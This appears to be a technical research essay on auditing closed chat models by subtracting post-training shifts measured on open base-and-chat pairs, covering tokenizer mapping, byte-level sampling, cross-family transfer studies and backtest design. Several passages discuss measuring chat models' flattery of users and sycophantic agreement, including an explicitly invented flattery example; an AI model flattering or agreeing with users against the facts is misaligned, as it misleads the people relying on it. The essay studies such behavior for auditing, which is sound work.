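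The blog post's author asked each chat model to repeat the string and noted which token it favored at the start of the reply, sometimes after supplying the first few words. The author then looked up the probability that each of five base models gave that token.

| Chat model | Favored token | Chat probability | Highest base probability | Second highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| text-ada-001 | Re | 24% | ada, 0.30% | davinci, 0.20% |
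| text-babbage-001 | An | 65% | babbage, 0.46% | code-davinci-002, 0.19% |
| text-curie-001 | Go | 12% | curie, 2.8% | code-davinci-002, 0.007% |
| text-davinci-002 | dis | 99.99% | code-davinci-002, 32% | davinci, 0.04% |
| text-davinci-003 | dist | 99.8% | code-davinci-002, 33% | ada, 0.06% |
| text-davinci-001 | inc | 67% | babbage, 0.016% | code-davinci-002, 0.007% |

The matches for curie and code-davinci-002 are convincing, with margins in the hundreds. Those for ada and babbage are much weaker, since each rests on one token and a margin of less than three. The test found no clear parent for text-davinci-001 or davinci-instruct-beta. One commenter on the post recommended measuring how often the method gives false matches or misses real ones on models of known ancestry before trusting it.

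Two chat models from the same base can also look unrelated. The base model code-davinci-002 gave "dis" and "dist" about a third of the probability each, but text-davinci-002 settled on one and text-davinci-003 on the other. An auditor should therefore compare a closed model with candidate base models rather than with other chat models. If the candidate is open-weight, the auditor can calculate its probabilities directly and only needs to sample the closed model repeatedly. But a developer can remove the evidence. Rumbelow and Watkins noted within days that OpenAI seemed to have patched ChatGPT.

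### One word, two tokenizers

If the closed model has its own vocabulary, some of its tokens will have no counterpart in the open pair. Suppose the closed model treats "ultimate" as one token, while the open pair splits it into "ult" and "imate". If the pair's post-training left the probability of "ult" at 0.04 but raised the probability of "imate" after it from 0.5 to 0.9, the probability of the whole word rose from 0.020 to 0.036, a shift of +0.59 in log probability. An auditor who matched "ultimate" with "ult" would find no shift.

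In the reverse case, the closed model splits a word that is one token for the open pair, so the open pair has to continue from a point inside the word where its tokenizer would never have made a break. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (Hayase, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from OLMo 2 1B, which has a single token for "world" with the space before it. After "Hello", the model gives that token a probability of about 0.03. After "Hello wor", the missing "ld" should be easier to predict, but the model gives it only about 0.0005 because its training data never divided the word there.

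### Mapping tokens to tokens

The solution that takes the least computation is a table that maps each token in one vocabulary to a token in the other. A program builds the table once and then only looks up entries. *Cross-model Control* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2024) describes three ways to map the tokens.

*Exact matching* pairs only identical tokens and makes no adjustment for the rest. In the reverse estimate, this treats post-training as if it had not changed the unmatched tokens' probabilities. Even identical tokens may not be equivalent. For example, in a vocabulary without "ultimate", the probability of the token "ult" includes the probability of "ultimate" as well as that of other words that start with "ult".

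*Minimum edit distance* matches each token to the one that takes the fewest single-character changes to reach. This leaves nothing unmatched, but spelling is a poor guide to meaning. "Ultimate" is two changes from both "ultimately" and "estimate", so the method can easily choose the wrong one. The auditor would then subtract the shift of an unrelated word.

Wu and colleagues' own method, *prefix matching with edit distance*, first limits the candidates to tokens that begin with "ultimate" or are prefixes of it, which in their example are "ultimately", "ult" and "u". It then picks the closest in spelling, "ultimately". When they used a small model to steer Mistral 7B, leaving out the prefix rule lowered the win rate on an instruction-following test from 33.3 to 30.2 percent.

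The difference is modest, and the better method still makes substitutions. "Ultimately" occurs in different places from "ultimate", so its shift may differ too. If the only candidate is a single letter, the borrowed shift carries very little information about the word. Wu and colleagues also point out that tokens from a language missing from the smaller vocabulary get no adjustment. These errors may matter little for making an assistant more helpful, but an audit of particular words needs a more exact method.

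### Converting tokens to bytes

Computers store text as bytes, each with one of 256 values. An ordinary English letter takes one byte and a Chinese character typically takes three. If every model gives probabilities for the next byte instead of the next token, they all use the same 256 options, and the auditor can do the subtraction with those probabilities.

Hayase and colleagues' program, ByteSampler, makes this conversion without retraining the model. It lists the token sequences that cover the text so far, in which only the last token may run past the end, and leaves out those the tokenizer would never produce. It then adds up the probabilities of the sequences that share the same next byte. As a simplified example, suppose the text so far is "ult" and the closed model can cover it with "ultimate", at a probability of 0.02, or "ultra", at 0.01. The next byte is then "i" with a probability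 of 0.67 or "r" with a probability of 0.33. An open pair that starts with the separate token "ult" also gives probabilities for these two letters.

The list stays short because most current tokenizers use *byte-pair encoding*, which builds tokens by repeatedly merging neighboring pieces of text. A sequence of these tokens is valid exactly when every pair of neighboring tokens in it is valid, so the program can discard invalid sequences quickly.

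The conversion distorts the model's predictions very little. On English text, OLMo 2 1B needed 0.87 bits per character with ByteSampler and 0.85 with its usual tokens (lower is better). Without the correction for words cut off in the middle, it needed 6.94. ByteSampler ignores the small probability that a model gives to invalid token sequences, but removing invalid next tokens changed the model's average error by about 0.03 percent.

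Logit arithmetic on bytes adds another approximation, because the program rescales the probabilities after every byte instead of every token. The difference between step-by-step and whole-answer calculations can therefore arise inside a word. Sampling settings such as top-p also affect bytes differently from tokens. ByteSampler automatically matches the markers for the beginning and end of a text, but the user has to match other special tokens by hand.

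The main drawback is speed. Llama 3.1 8B took 13.7 seconds to write 512 bytes one at a time, compared with 2.85 seconds using ordinary tokens, and logit arithmetic requires three models. ByteSampler supports the tokenizers of Llama 3, Qwen 3, OLMo 2 and gpt-oss, among others, but not those of Gemma 3 or Kimi K2.

### An OLMo pair steering Llama

Hayase and colleagues used ByteSampler to try proxy-tuning across model families. They took the shift between the two models in the OLMo 2 1B pair and added it to the Llama 3.1 8B base model.

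| Test | Llama 3.1 8B base | OLMo 2 1B chat model | Steered Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 (open-ended instructions), win rate | 0.9 | 33.5 | 33.5 |
| GSM8K (arithmetic word problems), accuracy | 55.3 | 51.9 | 76.6 |
| MMLU (academic knowledge), accuracy | 27.8 | 35.2 | 59.5 |

On arithmetic and academic questions, the steered model beat both the large base model and the small chat model by more than 20 points. It therefore benefited from both, even though their developers had used different pre-training data and vocabularies. On open-ended instructions, it only matched the small chat model, so the larger base model added nothing measurable.

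Part of the gain probably comes from answering in the right format. Guessing on MMLU's four-choice questions would score 25 percent. The Llama base model scored 27.8 percent when asked to reason before answering, with no examples, which almost certainly understates what it had learned. The researchers gave the chat model its template and the two base models a plain question-and-answer format, so the shift includes the effect of the template.

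The scores don't show how much of the gap the shift closed, because the steered model wasn't compared with a version of Llama 3.1 8B that had real post-training. Tülu 3 8B would have been a good comparison because it was trained from the same base model with a similar recipe.

### Matching vocabularies through a closed API

Byte-level conversion requires the closed model's tokenizer and its probabilities for the whole vocabulary, often at several points in the text, so an API that returns only 20 tokens per position isn't enough. For multiple-choice questions, exact matching is usually sufficient because the letters A to D are normally single tokens. The auditor should still check whether those tokens include a leading space in each vocabulary.

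For longer answers, an auditor can avoid the vocabulary mismatch by reweighting complete answers from the closed model. The two open models share a tokenizer, and each can score the finished text in its own tokens, regardless of the closed model's vocabulary.

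## How far post-training shifts agree across model families

Adding an OLMo shift to Llama raised Llama's test scores, so a shift can be useful outside its own family. The reverse estimate needs closer agreement because it relies on the two shifts matching token by token. Comparisons across families mostly find that post-training pushes models in similar directions but by different amounts, and the families agree less on more specific behaviors.

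### Identical training data

The closest agreement comes from a 2024 experiment in which Wu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, Llama 2 13B and Mistral 7B on the same 52,000 instructions with answers by GPT-4. Using the same prompts and answers for every model, they subtracted each model's log-probabilities before fine-tuning from those after it. They compared these shifts using Sinkhorn divergence, which measures how much work it takes to turn one set of values into another. For contrast, they repeated the comparison with one model in each pair fine-tuned instead on GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems.

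| Models compared | Distance with the same instruction data | Distance with instructions for one, arithmetic for the other |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B and Llama 2 7B | 0.66 | 3.52 |
| Mistral 7B and Llama 2 7B | 1.05 | 4.76 |
| Mistral 7B and Llama 2 13B | 0.75 | 3.38 |

Changing the data moved the shifts about 4.5 to 5.4 times further apart. Changing the family mattered much less, and Mistral's shift was almost as close to Llama 2 13B's as the smaller Llama model's was. This doesn't help an outsider much, because a closed model's developer doesn't disclose the data. But no developer makes an assistant from arithmetic problems alone, so two commercial post-training recipes probably differ less than the two datasets here.

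The comparison used only 50 prompts, and the heat maps that Wu and colleagues present as evidence of similarity cover a single question about the northern lights. Depending on how it is set up, Sinkhorn divergence can also be low for two shifts that affect different tokens, making them look similar.

Wu and colleagues then trained a model with 110 million parameters to supply the shift. During training, they added its logits to those of Llama 2 7B, whose weights they left unchanged. Afterwards, they attached the small model to other base models without further training and measured win rates on AlpacaEval, which tests how well models follow instructions.

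| Base model | Alone | With the small model | Fine-tuned directly | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 4.22 | 30.41 | 68.18 | 41% |
| Llama 2 13B | 5.34 | 39.04 | 75.16 | 48% |
| Mistral 7B | 6.83 | 33.29 | 79.91 | 36% |

The small model closed only 41 percent of the gap even for the Llama model it had trained with. Most of the shortfall on Mistral therefore probably comes from the small model's limits rather than from the move to another family.

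However, the small model learned its adjustments while attached to a large one, whereas the reverse estimate uses a shift measured between two finished checkpoints. A measured shift did much worse at this size. When Wu and colleagues fine-tuned the 110M model on its own and used ordinary proxy-tuning, the win rate of Llama 2 7B rose only from 4.22 to 8.47, and that of Llama 2 70B fell from 11.55 to 8.59.

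The length of training also affects the size of a shift. On 50 prompts, a small model that had gone through the data twice had a win rate of 64% at a strength of 2 and 54% at a strength of 1. One that had gone through it eight times had a win rate of 64% at 0.75 and 48% at 1. Two developers with identical data could therefore end up with shifts of different sizes, and an auditor would have to guess the ratio between them.

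### Moving a shift to another model

*Logit Grafting* (2026) applied the same arithmetic to newer models. Within one family, adding a 1.5B pair's shift to a 7B base model recovered 84 to 92 percent of the accuracy gap on mathematics benchmarks. The shift changed only 4 to 13 percent of the generated tokens, mostly where the next token was uncertain. The paper also mapped a 1.5B Qwen shift to Llama's vocabulary and added it to Llama 3 8B, whose accuracy on GSM8K rose by 15 percent.

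The within-family figure compares the steered model with the real 7B post-trained model. The cross-family figure measures the steered Llama's gain over the unsteered model, so it doesn't show how close the steered Llama came to a Llama model with its own post-training.

When two models have the same architecture, a developer can move the change in the weights instead. Cao, Wu and colleagues, in *ParamΔ for Direct Mixing*, did this for the case where a developer has upgraded its base model and wants to avoid repeating post-training:

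new chat weights = new base weights + (old chat weights − old base weights)

The result performed within 2 percent of real post-training. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) similarly trains a small set of weight changes on Olmo 3's base checkpoint and attaches them to the post-trained one. The changes need no conversion because the two checkpoints have the same architecture.

An outside auditor can't use either method, because both require the closed model's weights. Still, the ParamΔ result suggests that post-training carries over well between closely related models. A surrogate pair from the closed model's own developer, if one exists, is therefore a sensible first choice, though there is no guarantee that it will be a good match.

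### What an unaligned helper can do

Most transfer experiments compare a model with and without the borrowed shift. Chawla, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) added a control that separates the effect of post-training from the effect of the rest of the method. Their method, AlignBeam, uses a small chat model from another family as a helper to make the main model refuse harmful requests. It averages the two models' probabilities for the first few tokens, usually six, and keeps three different openings. The main model finishes each one alone, and a small judge model picks the safest. AlignBeam doesn't subtract the helper's base model, so it passes on all of the helper's preferences, not just its post-training shift.

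The main test combined the base version of Llama 3.1 8B with the chat version of Qwen 2.5 3B. The control used the base version of Qwen instead. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that received a recognizable refusal.

| Set of harmful requests | Llama alone | With Qwen base | With Qwen chat | Share of the gain reached with Qwen base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 17.5 | 69.4 | 94.4 | 67% |
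| HarmBench, standard | 15.0 | 52.1 | 79.6 | 57% |
| HarmBench, contextual | 8.1 | 38.7 | 79.0 | 43% |
| Sorry-Bench | 10.9 | 35.2 | 61.4 | 48% |

Roughly half the gain appeared without a post-trained helper, but a reader who saw only the second and fourth columns would have credited the whole gain to transferred alignment.

Chawla and colleagues attribute the base helper's effect to the search over several openings, but other explanations are possible. In their main experiments, the helper also reads a short safety prompt. On the standard HarmBench requests, removing that prompt lowered refusals with the chat helper from 80.2 to 66.5 percent, so the prompt may have contributed to the base helper's effect too. The Qwen base model may also have learned to refuse from assistant-like text in its training data. A newer Qwen base model, Qwen 3 8B, refused 91.9 percent of the AdvBench requests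 with no help.

Starting Llama's answer with the fixed words "I cannot comply with that request because" worked about as well as using the helper. A separate judge rated 99.0 percent of the AdvBench answers safe with this opening and 98.3 percent with AlignBeam. The two methods also produced similar refusal rates on one set of harmless requests, 23.7 and 22.3 percent. Very different interventions can evidently produce similar refusal rates, so similar rates are weak evidence that two shifts are alike.

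A further test found that the Llama and Qwen chat models had both learned to refuse, but in different words. With the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B as the helper, the judge rated 99.6 percent of the AdvBench answers safe. Only 7.1 percent contained any of the stock refusal phrases that the researchers searched for, compared with 94.4 percent with the Qwen helper. The reverse estimate works on words, so if the closed model refused the way Llama does, subtracting Qwen's shift would make Qwen's phrases less likely and leave many of the closed model's own refusals in the estimated base model.

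### Changes that many families share

Families agree fairly well on where post-training changes the next token. *Nudging* (2024) compared base and chat versions of Llama 2 70B, Gemma 2 27B and OLMo 7B, and found that in all three families they disagreed more often where the base model was less certain. This fits what Lin and colleagues found about connectives and disclaimers, since a writer usually has several acceptable ways to open a sentence. For reasoning models, *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) found that disagreements with an ordinary chat model clustered at the start of sentences, on phrases that introduce a step of thinking.

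Post-training changes different model families in only partly the same ways. *BehaviorBox* (2025) looked for kinds of text that one model predicts better than another. In both Llama 2 7B and OLMo 7B, the post-trained version was better at predicting conversational phrases and common multi-word constructions. But Llama's chat version got worse at source attributions and archival formatting, while OLMo's got worse at certain names and at words about influence and obstacles. An auditor who subtracted one family's shift from the other family's model would correct for losses that model never had.

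Model families also show a similar shift in how reliably they complete tasks. *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (Oh, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) compared 14 pairs of base and post-trained models from the Gemma 4, Ministral 3, Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3.5 families on three benchmarks that required using software tools over several turns. Models had up to 128 attempts at each task. Post-trained models usually did better on the first attempt, but base models often solved more tasks at least once.

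Gemma 4 31B is the clearest case of post-training shifting many tasks from sometimes solved to always or never solved. On a simulated shopping site, the base version solved 87.6 percent of the tasks in some but not all of its 128 attempts, and never solved the other 12.4 percent. The post-trained version solved 26 percent of the tasks every time and 30 percent some of the time, and never solved the other 44 percent.

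Oh and colleagues measure this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. For a limit of K attempts, they define

benefit from retries = average of (pass@K − pass@k) / (1 − pass@1), for k from 1 to K − 1

sharpening tax = base model's benefit from retries − post-trained model's benefit from retries

A task that a model always or never solves adds nothing to the numerator, because retrying makes no difference. With 128 attempts, the tax was positive in 36 of 42 combinations of model pair and benchmark.

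The effect was strongest in Gemma 4 and mildest in Qwen 3.5, and it generally grew with model size. On the shopping tasks, the base version of Gemma 4 31B overtook the post-trained version after about three attempts, while the 4B base model still trailed its post-trained version after 128. A small open pair may therefore understate what post-training did to a large closed model. The comparison also depends on the setup, because the researchers gave the base models a more forgiving interface that made the post-trained models worse.

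Two models can sharpen toward different answers, so one model's shift may be a poor substitute for another's even when both sharpen. Suppose two base models each choose A or B half the time. One developer's post-training raises A to 90 percent, and the other's raises B to 90 percent. The two chat models are equally consistent, so a measure of consistency would show the same change in both. If an auditor subtracts the first model's shift from the second chat model, the estimated base probability of A is about 1 percent. The true value is 50 percent, so the second chat model's unadjusted 10 percent is closer.

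Post-training can also make chat models similar by making up for different weaknesses in their base models. *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training* (2026) tested Qwen 3.5 and MiMo V2.5 on repairing real software. Both post-trained models edited the code, tested it, recovered from errors and submitted their work more reliably than their base versions did. But the Qwen base model already edited and tested often and mainly had trouble recovering from errors and finishing, while the MiMo base model tended to keep exploring the code without making effective edits. The researchers call the comparison descriptive because they ran the base and post-trained models under different protocols. Even so, if the chat models behave alike and the base models don't, post-training must have changed the two families differently.

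### A shared move away from human behavior

Post-training also tends to make models worse at predicting what people do. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, collected transcripts of psychology experiments with 208,021 participants and measured the probability each model assigned to the participants' responses. In the Qwen 3, Llama 3 and Olmo 3 families, the base model predicted responses better than its post-trained version in almost every comparison. The whole effect couldn't be explained by post-trained models putting more probability on the same answers.

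*Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) compared 120 pairs of base and post-trained models and found that which one better predicted human choices depended on the task. Base models predicted better by nearly 10 to 1 in games of several rounds, such as bargaining, where people retaliate and return favors. Post-trained models predicted better in one-round textbook games and in choices between lotteries. The paper concludes that post-training pushes models toward the choices that theory recommends, which improves their predictions when people actually make those choices. Because it covers so many pairs, the study is some of the best evidence that different developers' post-training shifts models in the same direction.

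Even within one model family, the size of the post-training shift varies by generation. Binz and colleagues found an average gap between base and instruction-tuned Qwen models of 0.02 standard deviations for Qwen 2, 0.04 for Qwen 2.5, 0.13 for Qwen 3 and 0.16 for Qwen 3.5. An auditor who used a Qwen 2 pair to correct a model resembling Qwen 3.5 would remove about an eighth of the average effect.

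Model families also differ in the size of the shift inside the model. *Same Targets, Different Computation* (2026) built hybrids from the earlier layers of one version of a model, base or instruction-tuned, and the later layers of the other. Adding the instruction-tuned later layers had an average effect of 0.76 logits after base earlier layers and 2.44 after instruction-tuned ones. The effect was larger after instruction-tuned layers in all five pairs tested, but the gap was twice as large in Mistral (2.53 logits) as in Llama (1.25 logits).

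### A direct test of borrowing

In *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether one pair's training changes can predict another's. They asked models to answer as particular kinds of people, changed one of 57 attributes (such as age or religious belief) at a time, and recorded how far the log-odds of answer A against answer B moved. If making the person more willing to take risks moves the base model's log-odds by 0.5 and the chat model's by 1.0, the *gain* is 2.

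The researchers compared two predictions of the chat model's effects, both starting from the effects in its own base model:

one multiplier: predicted effect = g × base effect

borrowed pattern: predicted effect = β × (other pair's gain for this attribute and task) × base effect

They chose g and β to fit the target model on 181 questions and scored the predictions on 45 new ones. Seven pairs of models with 7 to 9 billion parameters gave 42 ways to use one pair's pattern to predict another's. The borrowed pattern did worse than the single multiplier in 40 of the 42 cases, significantly in 29, and was never significantly better.

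A more flexible version, which could reduce or ignore the borrowed differences between attributes, avoided the significant losses but had a median improvement of only 0.03 points, where one point is 1 percent of the total squared size of the effects. Olmo 3's own gains improved its predictions by 3.1 points, so better predictions were possible, but borrowing from the other pairs didn't produce them.

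Noise explains little of the failure. Zhou and colleagues estimated the gains twice, from separate halves of the questions, and the two sets of estimates had correlations of 0.80 to 0.92 after adjustment for using only half the data. The median correlation between different pairs was 0.24 after removing the average gain.

Removing the average matters because a large shared component can make two patterns look almost identical. Suppose one developer's post-training multiplies the effect of age by 1.1 and that of religion by 0.9, and another's does the reverse. Without removing the average, the correlation between the two patterns is 0.98. Yet using one to predict the other, even with the best scaling factor, gives about four times the squared error of assuming the same multiplier for both attributes. Claims that shifts are "remarkably similar" across models therefore need to be checked with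 the average removed.

Borrowing a pattern from a model with the same base or developer didn't help either. Tülu 3 and Meta's Llama 3.1 chat model come from the same base model, but neither pair's pattern gave a significant advantage in predicting the other. Borrowing also didn't help among OLMo 2, Olmo 3 and Tülu 3, all from the Allen Institute, when the researchers compared only the change from supervised fine-tuning. Together with the experiment by Wu and colleagues, this suggests that a shift depends more on the details of the training data than on the base model or the developer. The two studies measured different things, so the inference is tentative.

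The overall strength of persona effects varied even more than their pattern. Post-training reduced their average size to 0.76 times the base level in one pair and raised it to 4.96 times in another. When a prompt gave both a country and a preference relevant to the question, post-training reduced the country's relative influence in Tülu 3, Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3 but increased it in Qwen 3.5.

A narrower measure was how often models correctly identified the direction of differences between groups in American surveys. Base models did so 54 to 70 percent of the time and post-trained models 57 to 70 percent. Of the seven pairs, only Llama 3.1 changed significantly, and it improved. Post-training may still have changed persona behavior in the other six, since the main experiment found large changes in how strongly models responded.

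The borrowed patterns had advantages that they wouldn't have in an audit of a closed model. The researchers knew the target's base effects and used its real chat model to choose the strength. However, they tested multipliers, while the reverse estimate subtracts a difference in log-probabilities. A multiplier can't represent an effect that post-training created where the base model had none. Their questions also allowed only two answers. The results are strong evidence against assuming that persona changes transfer, but they don't measure the error of a reverse estimate.

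### Which parts of a shift are likely to transfer

The evidence supports different degrees of confidence for different parts of a shift.

| Part of the shift | Likely to transfer? | What researchers have measured | What an auditor still has to infer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversational format | Yes | Llama and OLMo both improved at conversational phrases | That the closed model uses a similar format |
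| Style and common hedges | Probably, in direction | Three families changed most where the base model was uncertain | The strength in the closed model |
| Refusals | Partly | Two helpers produced similar safety ratings with different wording | Which requests and phrases the closed developer targeted |
| Persona | Probably not | Borrowed patterns lost to one multiplier in 40 of 42 cases | That large closed models differ as much as small open ones |
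| A developer's own policies | Probably not | Most chat models in one study moved toward their developer's home country | What the undisclosed policies are |
| Knowledge added in post-training | Probably not | A small model's news training raised GPT-3.5's score by 2.3 points | Which facts the closed developer added |

Nobody has measured most of these rows with a closed base model, so the second column is a judgment based on evidence from open models. The entries for policies and knowledge rest mainly on reasoning. A developer's rule about elections or facts about its latest products would have no counterpart in another developer's pair, like the "Great question" habit in the earlier example.

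Hedging is a borderline case because developers may agree on training models to add disclaimers to medical advice but disagree on whether models should take a side on abortion or immigration. The average shift over many prompts could therefore look similar in two families even if the shifts differ on the questions an auditor cares about.

### Why a forward gain says little about the reverse estimate

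Many different shifts can raise a benchmark score, because the benchmark measures only whether the final answer is acceptable. For example, on a question with one right and one wrong answer, a closed model's post-training might add 0.5 to the log-odds of the right answer, while an open pair's shift adds 3.

| Distribution | Log-odds of the right answer | Probability of the right answer |
|---|---|---|
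| Real closed base | −0.2 | 45% |
| Real closed chat | 0.3 | 57% |
| Real base plus the borrowed shift | 2.8 | 94% |
| Real chat minus the borrowed shift | −2.7 | 6% |

If the program always takes the likelier answer, the real chat model and the steered base model both get the question right. On the benchmark, the borrowed shift would appear to close the entire gap. But applying the same shift in reverse to the chat model gives an estimate of 6 percent for the base model's chance of the right answer, and the real figure is 45 percent. The chat model's own probability, without the shift, would have been a much better estimate.

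Post-training can also raise a model's score just by teaching it the format a test requires. In *ContractBench* (2026), where every task requires calls to software tools, all ten base models scored 0 percent because they didn't know the required format. A test can't measure whether a model would follow its rules if the model never makes a valid call, but *ContractBench* treats the contrast with the instruction-tuned versions as clean evidence that post-training teaches models to follow them. On another benchmark, Oh and colleagues raised the average share of tasks that eight base models solved within 32 attempts from 15 to 49 percent by using an interface that was more forgiving about format, without changing the weights.

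The forward test is also easier because a correct answer is the same for every model, so a shift that favors correct answers will help almost any base model that has the necessary knowledge. The auditor has to recover errors and odd habits particular to one base model, which requires removing the right amount from each token, including many that no benchmark scores. Ouyang and colleagues' steered model came close to the real chat model in test scores but still differed from it at most of the tokens that post-training had changed. A forward experiment would be more useful to an auditor if it reported how far the steered model's whole distribution was from the real chat model's on each prompt, as well as how many questions each model got right.

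## Testing the estimate on models whose base is public

A *backtest* measures the reverse estimate's error directly, whereas comparisons between families give only indirect evidence about the estimate. The tester picks an open chat model, treats it as closed, estimates its base using another family's base and chat pair, and compares the result with the real base model.

### How to run a backtest

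Suppose the target is Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and the surrogate is the Olmo 3 7B pair.

1. Before looking at any output from the Llama base model, the tester fixes the prompts, the behaviors to count, the surrogate pair and the strength of the subtraction.
2. The tester collects from the target only what a real API would return. To imitate the OpenAI models that still offer log-probabilities, that means the 20 most likely tokens at each position of the target's own replies. To imitate Claude Fable 5.1 or Gemini 3.6 Flash, it means sampled text alone.
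3. The tester subtracts the surrogate's shift. With 20 tokens, this is practical mainly for short answers whose tokens exist in both vocabularies. With text alone, the tester can reweight complete answers or work with rates of behavior.
4. Only then does the tester run the real Llama base model on the same prompts and score the estimate.

The order matters mainly because a tester who can see the true base can often find a strength that makes the estimate look good, and an auditor of a closed model can't. Tuning the strength is fair only if the tester does it on other targets.

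A backtest can also separate the sources of error. With full access, subtracting the target's own shift should return its base exactly, so any sizable difference suggests a bug. Repeating this with only 20 tokens per position shows how much error the API's limits cause. Replacing the target's own shift with the one from the Llama 3.1 70B pair adds error from the difference in model size, and using the Olmo pair adds error from the difference in developer.

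### Scoring the estimate

The most demanding measure is the average KL divergence per token, weighted by the real base model's probabilities:

KL per token = average over positions of Σ p_base × log(p_base / p_estimate)

The KL divergence from the base model's distribution to the estimate is infinite if the estimate gives zero probability to any token that the base model could produce, which would happen constantly with a 20-token list. The tester can avoid this by pooling the unlisted tokens into a single "other" outcome in both distributions. Pooling never raises the KL divergence and usually lowers it, so scores from lists of different lengths aren't comparable. Base and chat models' predictions are more alike on answers that the chat model wrote, so a tester with full access should also score the estimate on text written by the base model.

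An average over all positions shows little about the few that post-training changed. Lin and colleagues count a position as shifted if the base model ranks the chat model's token below third, and *Nudging* uses the same rule. Scoring an estimate by how often it correctly labels positions as shifted or unshifted would work poorly, because most positions don't shift. In the Llama 2 data from Lin and colleagues, about 92 percent of positions were unshifted by this rule, so an estimate that found no shifts would be right about 92 percent of the time.

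A better test measures how many of the real shifts the estimate finds and how many of its reported shifts are real. Suppose 78 of 1,000 positions shifted, and the estimate marks 90, 45 of them correctly. It has found 58 percent of the shifts, and half of its marks are right. Marking 90 positions at random would find about seven shifts. The tester should also separately score the positions where the surrogate pair shows no shift, because the estimate is likely to miss habits peculiar to the target there.

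For behavior, the natural measure is the signed error in percentage points. If the estimate is too low for nearly every target, it has a bias that the tester might be able to correct.

### Baselines and controls

The reverse estimate is worth making only if it beats simpler guesses. The simplest is to use the chat model unchanged, assuming that post-training did nothing. Another is to use the surrogate's base model directly.

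The tester can also try to get base-like text from the chat model. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) reports that Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, an instruction-tuned model, wrote text resembling pre-training data when given only the marker that opens a document. A closed model's API normally adds a chat template, so an auditor would have to ask the model, in the user's turn, to continue a passage. The backtest should use the same method, though it may work less well because the model can treat the passage as a request.

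A pair from the target's own family gives a rough upper limit on how accurate the estimate can be. Meta probably post-trained its 8B and 70B models in similar ways, so when the 8B model is the target, another developer's pair should rarely do better than the 70B pair. If even the 70B pair gives a bad estimate, searching other developers' pairs for a better match is unlikely to help.

The tester also needs a mismatched pair as a control, such as a base model and a version of it fine-tuned only on arithmetic word problems. The shift between those two models should have little to do with flattery. If subtracting it works nearly as well as subtracting a real assistant's shift, the improvement comes from something unrelated to flattery, such as making the chat model's distribution less concentrated. Chawla and colleagues found a similar effect in the forward direction, where a helper without post-training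 produced about half the gain in refusals.

### An invented example

All the numbers in this example are invented. The target chat model flatters the user in 62 percent of its answers, and its real base model does so in 41 percent. In the surrogate pair, the rates are 54 percent for the chat model and 28 percent for the base. The surrogate's post-training therefore multiplied the odds of flattery by about 3. Dividing the target chat model's odds of 1.63 by that factor gives estimated odds of 0.54 for its base model, or a rate of 35 percent.

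| How the tester estimates the base rate | Estimate | Distance from the true 41% |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse estimate, same family | 39% | 2 points |
| Reverse estimate, another family | 35% | 6 points |
| Reverse estimate, mismatched pair | 52% | 11 points |
| Another family's base model, used directly | 28% | 13 points |
| Chat model continuing plain text | 57% | 16 points |
| Chat model unchanged | 62% | 21 points |

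The best baseline is the other family's base model, which misses by 13 points. The reverse estimate misses by 6:

share of error removed = 1 − |estimate − true rate| / |best baseline − true rate| = 1 − 6/13 = 54%

This measure is closely related to the share of the gap closed, which Liu and colleagues used for proxy-tuning. It depends heavily on the baseline. With the unchanged chat model as the baseline, the same estimate removes 71 percent of the error.

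There are several reasons to be cautious about the 54 percent. The mismatched pair also removes 15 percent, so part of the improvement may not depend on having the right kind of post-training. The average of the two simplest baselines, 28 and 62 percent, is 45 percent, which is closer to the truth than the reverse estimate. That may be luck, but if the average did as well on many targets, the subtraction would be unnecessary. Sampling error is also large. With 625 independent answers from each model, the 6-point error has a standard error of about 4 points, because the estimate combines noise from three measured rates and the true base rate is also noisy.

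### What counts as the true base rate

The backtest takes the measured rate of the real base model as the truth, but that rate depends on how the tester measures it.

Prompt format is the first thing to control. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) compares the base and chat versions of Llama 3.1 8B. The base model received plain text to complete, while the chat model received a user's turn and the start of a reply. Because this difference in phrasing could have affected the results, the researchers also gave the chat model the base model's wording inside the chat template. They then examined attention heads, which carry information from one position in the text to another. The two versions shared seven of the ten heads with the strongest effects in the early group and nine of the ten in the late group. The chat model's ten strongest early heads had more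 than twice the effect that the same heads had in the base model (0.116 against 0.051). The mechanism for agreeing with the user was thus already present before post-training, which strengthened part of it.

Using the same template on both models may not be enough to isolate the change of interest. In Nakamura's measurements of internal activations, the largest change between base and chat models still reflected something common to harmful and harmless prompts, even with the template on both. Subtracting the average change on harmless prompts made the change specific to refusals clearer. Its similarity to a known "refusal direction", where 1 is a perfect match, rose from 0.34 to 0.77 in Llama, from 0.39 to 0.86 in Gemma and from 0.18 to 0.50 in Qwen. A tester measuring behavior can make a similar correction by adding prompts in which the user expresses no opinion and subtracting the change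 on those.

Base models often need a few worked examples in the prompt to do the intended task. Chan and colleagues warn that a model may copy the examples' format or give each answer about as often as the examples do. If three of four examples contradict the user, the base model may well contradict the user more often. Balancing the examples and trying several sets would show how much the rate of contradiction depends on them.

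Off-task answers are harder to handle. Chan and colleagues gave 13 base models thousands of short arguments such as "If Ann had lunch, then Sam made dinner. Ann had lunch. Therefore," and the same number in which the second sentence was "Sam made dinner." Concluding "Sam made dinner" is valid in the first version, while concluding "Ann had lunch" is invalid in the second. Most of the models completed most prompts of both kinds with these conclusions, apparently following a pattern in the wording. Some models, notably Gemma 3 1B, seemed to avoid the invalid conclusion, but they had often written some other irrelevant or invalid sentence, for example by mixing up who had which meal. An automatic scorer that searched only for the expected fallacy would have counted these answers as logically sound.

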